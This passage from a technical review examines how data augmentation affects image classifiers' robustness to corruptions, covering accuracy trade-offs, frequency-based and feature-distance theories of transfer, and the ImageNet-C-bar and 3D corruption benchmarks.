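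One possible remedy is to soften the label, so that a heavily distorted image of a frog might count as 70% frog instead of 100%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) sets this percentage from the strength of the alteration, partly using data on human vision. It reports that the benefit shrinks when training combines several augmentations.

Two defences can also cover the same corruptions, so that combining them adds little. On Gaussian noise, DeepAugment alone lowers ResNet-50's corruption error from 80 to 49 and AugMix alone lowers it to 67, but using both lowers it only to 46. The two overlap less on contrast, where the error falls from 71 to 61 with DeepAugment, 57 with AugMix and 48 with both, about what independent effects would give. In Yoo and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-10-C, adding adversarial training to AugMix did not reduce the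 error, which was 15.2% with AugMix alone and 15.4% with both.

A small network may also lack the capacity to learn many alterations and still tell the classes apart, though the evidence for this is indirect. DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 24.2%, but lowered that of a ResNeXt-101 with over three times as many parameters from 20.7% to 20.1%. Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix did not improve the smaller ResNet-18's results on ImageNet-C, but they trained it for only 50 epochs, so the cause may be short training rather than the network's size.

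### When augmentation removes the evidence for the label

Whether altering an image preserves its label depends on the task. In *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, Salem and Diab (2026) studied a system that identifies materials for a laser cutter. Laser light scattered by a rough surface forms a grainy interference pattern, called speckle, which depends on the surface's fine structure. Blurring a speckle pattern removes the grain that identifies the material, whereas a mildly blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog.

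One study trained 120 networks to recognise 30 materials, covering 20 augmentation policies, two architectures and three random seeds. It scored each network by average F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. All the policies that used blur scored below 0.11 with both architectures. Policies that added noise drawn independently for each pixel also scored poorly, at about 0.23 or less for EfficientNet-B0. Noise correlated between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the grain's structure, was associated with higher scores in a regression across the policies. At medium strength, it was among the best policies for EfficientNet-B0, but so was plain random cropping.

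Salem and Diab tested on new, unaltered images of the same physical samples, so their results show the loss in clean accuracy but not any gain under corruption. If the blur policies blurred every training image, some of the collapse may also come from the mismatch between blurred training images and sharp test images. Even so, a standard list of augmentations is unsafe for images whose labels depend on fine texture, which could include some medical scans.

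### Clean accuracy and computing time

Making a classifier more robust to corruptions doesn't always reduce its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, AugMix and PRIME improve both robustness and clean accuracy, and adversarial noise training leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentations on four datasets and found cases where both improved, where both got worse, and where either one improved while the other got worse. On CIFAR-100, randomly chosen operations improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, while style transfer reduced both.

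Strong or numerous defences often trade clean accuracy for robustness. DeepAugment alone raises ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7%, and AugMix alone raises it to 77.5%, but using both lowers it to 75.8%. In another comparison, adding Suppress and Diversify to AugMix lowers clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.9%.

Modas and colleagues scaled the strength of PRIME's alterations up and down, training a new network each time. At first, stronger alterations raised accuracy on corrupted images and lowered it on clean ones. Past a certain strength, both accuracies fell slightly. That strength was near PRIME's normal setting on 100 ImageNet classes but only a fifth of the normal setting on CIFAR-10, so copying a setting from another dataset can lower accuracy on both kinds of image.

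The added training time varies widely. Suppress and Diversify adds about a third of a second to a few epochs that each take 38 minutes. Style transfer with TrivialAugment slows training far more than AugMix or PRIME, making an epoch about 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-100. NoisyMix makes it 2.1 times as long. None of these methods slows the finished classifier, whereas diffusion-based correction and test-time adaptation add computation for as long as it is in use.

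Adaptation can still help a robustly trained network. When Modas and colleagues re-estimated the normalisation statistics of a PRIME-trained ResNet-18 from eight corrupted images, its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 71.6% to 75.3%.

### The break-even share of corrupted images

Whether a loss on clean images is worthwhile depends on how often corrupted ones occur. Suppose corrupted images make up a share $p$ of the traffic, and a defence loses $a$ points of accuracy on clean images and gains $b$ on corrupted ones. Overall accuracy changes by

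$$-(1-p)a+pb,$$

which is positive when $p>a/(a+b)$. With a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 4, the defence pays when $p$ exceeds $1.2/5.2$, or about 23%. If 10% of 100,000 images are corrupted, the defence causes 1,080 extra mistakes on clean images and prevents 400 on corrupted ones. If 40% are corrupted, it causes 720 and prevents 1,600.

An engineer combining defences should repeat the calculation for each added part. PRIME alone is worth using whatever share of the traffic is corrupted, because it improves both clean and corrupted accuracy, but that doesn't justify adding DeepAugment to it. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracies in percent, with ImageNet-C representing the corrupted traffic.

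| Already in use | Added | Clean | Corrupted | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | DeepAugment | 77.5 → 75.8 | 48.3 → 58.1 | 15% |
| PRIME | DeepAugment | 77.0 → 75.5 | 55.0 → 59.9 | 23% |
| Nothing | Suppress and Diversify | 75.7 → 74.5 | 39.2 → 42.7 | 26% |
| Adversarial noise | Stylised images | 76.1 → 74.1 | 50.4 → 52.6 | 48% |

These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on a corrupted image is $k$ times as serious as one on a clean image, the condition becomes $p>a/(a+kb)$. Designers of a driving system that must recognise pedestrians in fog might set $k$ to 3, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 23% to 9%. If mistakes on clean images are instead twice as serious, $k$ is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 37.5%.

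A smaller gain has the same effect as a smaller $k$. If the corruption in a camera's images is mostly mild blur, and the gain on those corrupted images is 2 points instead of 4, the threshold is again 37.5%. For this reason, $b$ should be measured on images that represent the camera's own conditions.

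## Predicting which unseen corruptions a defence will cover

Engineers can measure a defence's gain only on corruptions that have already been collected or simulated. Predicting the gain on other corruptions requires a theory of why training on one alteration helps with a different corruption. Researchers have tested two such theories. One is based on comparing the spatial frequencies that the alteration and the corruption affect. The other is based on comparing how they change an image's features, the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label.

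### Slow and fast variation in an image

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Low-frequency waves have wide stripes and form the broad layout, such as a bright sky above a dark road. High-frequency waves have stripes only a few pixels wide and form edges, fur and grain. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of every wave. In ordinary photographs, most of the energy is in the low frequencies.

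Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, subtracted each clean image $x$ from its corrupted version $c(x)$ and looked at which frequencies the difference contains. They summarise the result as the share of its energy at high frequencies,

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2},$$

where $H$ removes all but the high frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at every frequency, so it contains far more high-frequency energy than a photograph does. Many blurs remove fine detail, so the difference they make is also largely high-frequency. Fog and changes in contrast mostly alter the low frequencies.

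The labels vary between papers, especially for blur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, put the blurs and snow in a middle group, between noise (high) and brightness, contrast, fog and frost (low). They class elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression as mixed. Other researchers call Gaussian blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because blurring leaves the low frequencies in the picture. Calculating the share is safer than relying on the label.

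### Mapping a network's sensitivity

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave pattern scaled to length 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The error rate for each wave becomes one point on a heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

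An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was robust only to the lowest frequencies, as in the AugMix study's version of this test. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

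The results on CIFAR-10-C follow the same pattern. The table gives percent accuracy for selected corruptions. AutoAugment here is the mixture of image operations found by search, described earlier, without its brightness and contrast changes.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
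| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

Training on Gaussian noise gained 25 points on shot noise but lost 18 on fog and 25 on contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

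They tested this by filtering the images instead of adding noise. On ImageNet, a network that received only the lower frequencies improved in accuracy from 41.9% to 60.0% on glass blur but fell from 57.2% to 40.3% on fog. One that received only the higher frequencies fell to 34.6% on glass blur and rose to 64.6% on fog. This is good evidence for the theory because only the frequencies available to the network changed. However, the improvement on fog did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where removing low frequencies reduced accuracy on every corruption.

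### The loss on fog depends on how the noise is added

When Yin and colleagues added noise to every ImageNet training image, accuracy on fog fell by about ten points. Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of each batch, and accuracy fell by just two points on fog and not at all on contrast.

Zhang and colleagues added noise to a single square patch of each image when training a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% on Gaussian noise, and slightly on fog (38.4% to 40.2%) and contrast (45.8% to 47.8%). The only losses were small, such as 1.8 points on Gaussian blur and 1.4 on snow. The rest of each image keeps its fine detail, so this training is less likely to make the network ignore high frequencies altogether.

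Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, control the balance between frequencies directly. They calculate how strongly the loss reacts to each pixel, take the Fourier transform of those reactions, and record the share $P_k$ of the total power in each frequency band $k$. This replaces hundreds of separate tests with one calculation per image. Training can then include the penalty

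$$\lambda\sum_k P_k\log P_k,$$

which is lowest when the network is equally sensitive to all bands. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

On 25 ImageNet classes at severity 2, the penalty raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.6% to 59.7% on fog, from 40.9% to 53.0% on contrast and from 59.2% to 65.8% on defocus blur. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.6% to 88.5%, so part of the gain on corrupted images comes from better overall accuracy. Training with Gaussian noise again lowered accuracy, to 35.0% on fog and 27.1% on contrast. Krishnamachari and colleagues give no results for the noise corruptions, so we can't tell from the table whether the penalty helps there too.

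### What frequency does not explain

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise can fail to protect a network against fog, which is also a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that has the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. This lowered accuracy on fog at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe, even though the heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

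Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs have little energy, but would lose most of the picture if it ignored low frequencies. Another possible reason is that fog noise matches real fog only in the strength of its waves. The waves in real fog line up to form a pale veil, but fog noise positions them at random.

There is a similar gap for blur. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy images. Training on noise likewise hardly changed accuracy on blurred images. Both corruptions mainly alter high frequencies by Yin and colleagues' measure, so frequency alone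 would predict at least some transfer. But blur removes fine detail while noise adds false detail, and the share of high-frequency energy doesn't capture this difference. Rusak and colleagues did find transfer from noise to blur, with a different architecture and far more training images, so the lack of transfer may be specific to this set-up.

A network's bias towards low frequencies also doesn't predict its general robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They measured each network's low-frequency bias as its accuracy on images stripped of their higher frequencies, divided by its clean accuracy. Across all 48, this bias had no meaningful correlation with average accuracy on corrupted and naturally difficult images. Networks that could recognise at least some images from high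 frequencies alone tended to do better, but the benefit soon levelled off. These results are consistent with the trade-off between noise and fog, since the effects of a bias that helps with one and hurts with the other can cancel out in an average.

### Sensitivity depends on the task

A heat map made for one dataset may not apply to another. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

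The difference can be large for images without clear objects. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on tissue scans, fabrics, ground surfaces and other images in which fine patterns matter more than shape. The networks relied mostly on a few very low frequencies, which carry background features such as shading, rather than on the high frequencies one might expect. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur, which removes high frequencies, made little difference. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 40% on foggy images and up to 10% on clean ones.

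The type of augmentation also matters. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to find the smallest set of frequencies that a trained network needs. Adversarial training and random changes of scale shifted this set towards low frequencies, while random rotation shifted it towards high ones. Their data covered only five ImageNet classes.

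In models that combine images with text, the prompt can also change the result. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that its wording alters which image frequencies the model uses. The basic logic of the heat map still holds for such models, since *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that noise of equal strength was most harmful at the frequencies to which a model was most sensitive.

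### Measuring transfer directly

The most direct way to find out whether training on one corruption helps with another is to try it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, train one network on corruption $c_1$, a second on $c_2$ and a third on clean images only. Let $R^m_c$ be network $m$'s accuracy on corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

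$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the corruption being tested. If training on noise improves performance on blur half as much as training on blur does, and training on blur improves performance on noise 30% as much as training on noise does, the score is 0.4.

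On 100 ImageNet classes, the noises overlapped strongly with one another, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression all overlapped significantly. This agrees with the frequency theory, since they all damage fine detail. Laugros and colleagues also found that two corruptions, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it, did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. Stylised training, adversarial noise training and DeepAugment all did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both corruptions. The drawback of the method is the computation it needs, as scoring the 15 types with two architectures required 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor.

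In a related test on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained networks on every corruption except one. Accuracy on the omitted corruption rose from 54.3% to 90.2% for impulse noise and from 56.8% to 85.0% for glass blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog. Fog had less room for improvement, but its error rate also fell by only about 6%, compared with 78% for impulse noise. Few of the training corruptions resembled fog, whereas some, such as shot and speckle noise, closely resembled impulse noise.

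### The distance between an augmentation and a corruption

The second theory makes "close relative" precise. Mintun and colleagues start with a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the usual cropping and mirroring. Let $\hat f(x)$ be its last hidden layer's output for image $x$. They describe a transformation $t$, which can be an augmentation or a corruption, by the average change it causes over a fixed sample of images $\mathbb{D}_S$:

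$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transformations are perceptually similar if their vectors lie close together, even if the code that produces them has nothing in common.

An augmentation method such as AugMix produces a different transformation each time, so it corresponds to a cloud of vectors. The obvious way to compare it with a corruption is to measure the distance between the two averages. Mintun and colleagues instead measure from the nearest sample. With $\mathbb{A}$ a set of transformations drawn from the augmentation method $p_a$, and $p_c$ the distribution of the corruption, the minimal sample distance (MSD) is

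$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

This example uses invented vectors with two numbers each (real ones have many more). A corruption changes one image's features by (3, 2) and another's by (5, 4), so its vector is the average, (4, 3). Two augmentation methods produce four samples each.

| Method | Samples | Average | Distance from average to (4, 3) | MSD |
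|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| Broad | (4, 2), (−4, 1), (1, −4), (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The broad method is much closer to the corruption by MSD, because its sample at (4, 2) is only 1 away, although the narrow method looks closer by its average. The broad method also has a sample 1 away from a quite different corruption at (−4, 0), while the narrow method's nearest sample is 4.12 away.

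Distance to the nearest augmented sample (MSD) predicts error better than distance between averages because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error and MSD stayed low until the share was almost zero. The distance between averages is also a poor measure for broad augmentation methods, because a method whose samples come near many different corruptions can't have its average close to all of them.

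### The experiment with 512 augmentation schemes

To test MSD on a large scale, Mintun and colleagues took the nine basic operations used in AugMix, five that change geometry and four that change colour. Including or excluding each operation gives $2^9=512$ schemes. They trained a WideResNet with each scheme and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C. For each scheme, they also drew 100,000 sample transformations and found the one nearest to each corruption.

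They then ranked the schemes by MSD and by error for each corruption. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Corruption | Rank correlation | Corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | Fog | 0.68 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | Frost | 0.66 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | Contrast | 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | Snow | 0.65 |
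| Zoom blur | 0.77 | Pixelation | 0.35 |
| Elastic | 0.77 | JPEG | 0.33 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | Brightness | 0.27 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | | |

The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and schemes closer to the corruption had lower errors. None of the 512 schemes added noise or blur, yet the correlations were highest for noise and blur corruptions. When Mintun and colleagues used a different network to compute the features, the pattern was similar, though the correlation fell to 0.53 for snow and 0.08 for brightness.

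An operation can resemble a corruption that has a different name. Overlaid shifted copies resemble motion blur, and schemes that included a sideways shift had a much smaller MSD to motion blur than other schemes did, but about the same MSD to dissimilar corruptions. Including solarising, which inverts pixels above a brightness threshold, had the same effect for impulse noise, because both add bright pixels to the picture.

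Published augmentation methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, was close to the noise corruptions and also to glass blur. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random, so it behaves partly like noise. This may also be why Gaussian noise training helped a lot with glass blur but little with other blurs in Yin and colleagues' results.

### Where the distance fails

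Mintun and colleagues suggest that MSD fails to predict error on brightness because brightness is a single simple property that varies greatly between ordinary photographs, so the network's features may represent it poorly. They offer no explanation for pixelation or JPEG compression. AutoAugment is an exception on fog, where MSD did not predict its error. MSD also does not explain why training on stylised images helps, since these seem very different from every kind of corrupted image.

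The correlations could also have causes other than similarity. A scheme with more operations produces more varied samples, which tends to lower its MSD to every corruption, and variety might help for other reasons too. The results for shifting and solarising are stronger evidence for similarity, because each operation brought the schemes closer only to the corruption it resembles.

An augmentation that resembles a corruption seems to help partly by putting the network's features on the right scale in advance, as re-estimating batch normalisation statistics does at test time. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images and re-estimated only these statistics, using augmented images. MSD still correlated strongly with the error, though less than after full training.

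### How many similar samples a network needs

With a broad augmentation method, most training images are unlike any given corruption, but this does little harm to robustness. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on subsets of different sizes. About 1,000 transformations chosen at random worked as well as the roughly 5 million that AugMix normally produces during training, and about 100 of the nearest ones were enough to do slightly better.

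Training only on the nearest transformations improved accuracy by about one point, while training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about five. Having some similar images in training therefore matters much more than having many. Adding a new family of augmentations makes those that help with the old corruptions rarer, but it reduces accuracy on these corruptions only slightly and may increase it much more on corruptions that resemble the new family.

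### Using both tools before training

Both tools need examples of the corruption, so they can predict performance on a corruption the network has not seen only if the engineer has thought of it. For corruptions the engineer has not thought of, a broad mixture is the best available choice because it is more likely to include something similar to whatever occurs.

If examples of the corruption are available, the first step is to calculate which frequencies it changes and to make a heat map of the existing network. Small CIFAR-10 images have just over 500 distinct waves, so a map based on 1,000 test images takes about half a million classifications and no training. If the corruption falls at high frequencies where the network is weak, training with noise is reasonable to try, preferably with clean images or clean regions kept in. If it falls at low frequencies, the map is a reason to avoid heavy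 noise training, but the fog noise experiment showed that the map doesn't identify what to add instead.

The heat map and the wave-based corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are no longer fair tests once the network has trained on single waves. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that AugSVF greatly reduced errors across the whole map on CIFAR-10, but tests on other corruptions are better evidence. For example, *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) reports that AFA improves robustness to common corruptions with a negligible loss of clean accuracy.

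MSD is more useful for choosing between particular augmentations. The engineer computes it from each candidate to each expected corruption and looks for a mixture that is not far from any of them. The correlations are for one corruption at a time, so MSDs to fog can be compared with each other but not with MSDs to blur. A short training run is a better guide for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression, where the correlations are low. On CIFAR-10, the method saves little time because collecting the features takes up to an hour on one graphics processor, about as long as training a network. The saving could be much larger on ImageNet, where training a ResNet-50 took Mintun and colleagues about 20 hours on eight processors.

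### Why removing operations by name is not enough

Removing the augmentations that share a name with a test corruption does not make the corruption new to the network, as shifting and solarising show. AutoAugment's results in the first table fit this account. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, but accuracy on contrast still rose from 82.3% to 95.3%. The largest gain was 31 points on impulse noise, compared with 11 on shot noise. AutoAugment includes solarising, which would explain the difference.

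Mintun and colleagues recommend treating similar transformations with the same caution as identical ones. Reporting the MSD between the training augmentations and each test corruption would help readers judge how new the corruption was. A small distance is good evidence that the network has trained on something similar, but a large distance is weaker evidence that it has not. For example, blue noise, which spreads dark specks over the picture, is far from impulse noise by this measure, although the two are conceptually similar and every augmentation that Mintun and colleagues tested on blue noise improved accuracy on it.

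## Testing a defence on corruptions it was not built for

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to measure how much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from augmentations that resemble its corruptions. Newer test sets use corruptions that depend on scene depth, photographs taken with bad camera settings, and distortions so artificial that they are probably absent even from training sets of billions of web images.

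### Building ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues started with 30 new corruptions adapted from image filters and noise generators available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that hide part of the picture. Each corruption came in ten strengths, and a person could still interpret the image at every strength.

Simply picking the corruptions least like those of ImageNet-C would have favoured the most destructive ones, since a badly damaged image differs from almost everything. The team therefore held difficulty constant. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruption types at five strengths, and admitted a set only if an ordinary network's average error on it was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. They then measured how far each candidate set $\mathbb{C}'$ lay from ImageNet-C, written $\mathbb{C}$:

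$$d(\mathbb{C}',\mathbb{C})=\mathbb{E}_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}\Big[\min_{c\in\mathbb{C}}\big\|\bar f(c')-\bar f(c)\big\|\Big],$$

where $\bar f(c)$ is the average change that corruption $c$ makes to an image's features. Because of the minimum, a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from every corruption in ImageNet-C. The ten types that added most to this distance, on average, became ImageNet-C-bar.

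These ten are blue, brown, plasma and Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and caustic refraction, which looks like a view through rippling water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before looking at any augmentation results, so they did not choose corruptions for defeating particular methods.

### How much of each gain survives

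The table gives ResNet-50's raw error in percent and how many points each kind of training lowers it. The last column leaves out two of the ten new corruption types, blue noise and the checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues give the averages used for that column for AutoAugment, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, and the other entries are calculated from their results for each type.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Fall, ImageNet-C | Fall, C-bar | Fall, C-bar without two types |
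|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

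Every augmentation helps less on the new corruptions. AugMix and Patch Gaussian are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. The last three rows come from single published networks with different training settings, which may account for some of the fall in error.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five published networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation. They found no consistent rise in error from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, so ImageNet-C-bar is not simply a harder test. A small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar, while the error of a ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs rose from 38.1% to 39.2%.

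Blue noise and the checkerboard account for nearly all of AutoAugment's gain on the new set and most of Patch Gaussian's. Blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, so a gain on it is weak evidence that a defence generalises. The checkerboard hides parts of the image, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment handles it because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the training images.

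The average gain from combining DeepAugment and AugMix depends less on these two types, but the gains are still uneven. The combination lowers the error by 33.7 points on blue noise, 31.0 on single-frequency noise and 15.0 on concentric sine waves. The gain is under four points on each of the other seven types, and the error rises slightly on two of them. The mean gain is 9.4 points and the median is about 3.4. If the ten types were a random sample of possible corruptions, the standard error of that mean would be about four points, so the average is a poor forecast of the gain on an eleventh type.

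On small images the losses can be worse. One corruption in the CIFAR-10 version of the test is transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that misaligns the colours. Patch Gaussian raised the error on it from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2%.

### AugMix in a 2026 comparison

*Suppress and Diversify* reports newer results for ResNet-50 trained in several ways. The corruption figures are mCEs, so lower is better. ImageNet-3DCC, explained below, is a test set with depth-based corruptions. Label smoothing is training with softened labels.

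| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |

TrivialAugment, whose operations overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, has the lowest mCE on ImageNet-C, but AugMix and Mixup both beat it on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup improves more on ImageNet-C-bar (8.0 points) than on ImageNet-C (5.0 points). It trains the network on blended photographs, which may prepare it for the patterns that several ImageNet-C-bar corruptions lay over the image.

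In the 2026 study, AugMix gains 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and keeps its whole gain on ImageNet-C-bar, at 4.6 points, whereas Mintun and colleagues found that it lost two fifths. Part of the difference arises because the 2026 study reports mCE and the older one reports raw error. Converted roughly to raw error, the 2026 gains are about 3 points on ImageNet-C and 3.5 on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 8.9 and 5.3 in the older study. The results therefore differ mainly on the familiar corruptions, where the older AugMix network gained almost three times as much. Different training could explain this, since a network that has learned less from augmentations resembling ImageNet-C would lose less of its gain on corruptions that don't resemble them. In both studies, AugMix reduces raw error on unfamiliar corruptions by a few points.

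### Corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar both treat a photograph as a flat sheet. In a real fog, a nearby car stays clear while the trees behind it vanish, and when a camera moves sideways, close objects blur more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each point in the scene. For fog they use the standard optical model,

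$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the colour of the light in the air, $d(x)$ is the distance and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. With $\beta=0.05$ per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its own light and an object 60 metres away keeps 5%.

To imitate a shallow depth of field, the program splits the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the part in focus, and recombines them. To imitate camera motion, it converts the picture into a 3D point cloud, renders the view from several positions along a path, fills the gaps that appear behind objects, and combines the views.

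ImageNet photographs come without depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with MiDaS, a network that predicts it from a single picture. To check the estimates, they corrupted scenes of known depth twice, once using the true depth and once using the estimate. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. In a second check, its errors on their refocused images had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors on images made with Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic effects. Both checks used a network that predicts surface orientation, so they are indirect evidence for classifiers. They also compare artificial images with other artificial images, because labelled photographs of real corruptions were scarce.

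The classification version, ImageNet-3DCC, uses 12 of the corruptions. Networks that do well on ImageNet-C generally do well on it too, but some differences between them disappear. Adversarial noise training beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but roughly ties with it on ImageNet-3DCC, where adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helps much less. Noise makes up a fifth of ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC also includes low-light and sensor noise, but more of its corruption types involve focus, motion, lighting and video compression.

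Two networks with nearly equal scores on one benchmark can differ by several points on others. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the transformers MaxViT-B and VOLO-D3 had mCEs of 46.5 and 46.9 on ImageNet-C. MaxViT-B had a much lower error on ImageNet-C-bar, at 39.5 compared with 47.8, but a higher error on ImageNet-3DCC, at 49.4 compared with 45.9.

### The dispute over real photographs

None of this establishes that results on artificial corruptions predict results on real photographs. Taori and colleagues doubted that they do, and tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 artificial corruptions and seven test sets of unmodified images. One of these sets was ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs gathered by repeating the procedure behind the original test set.

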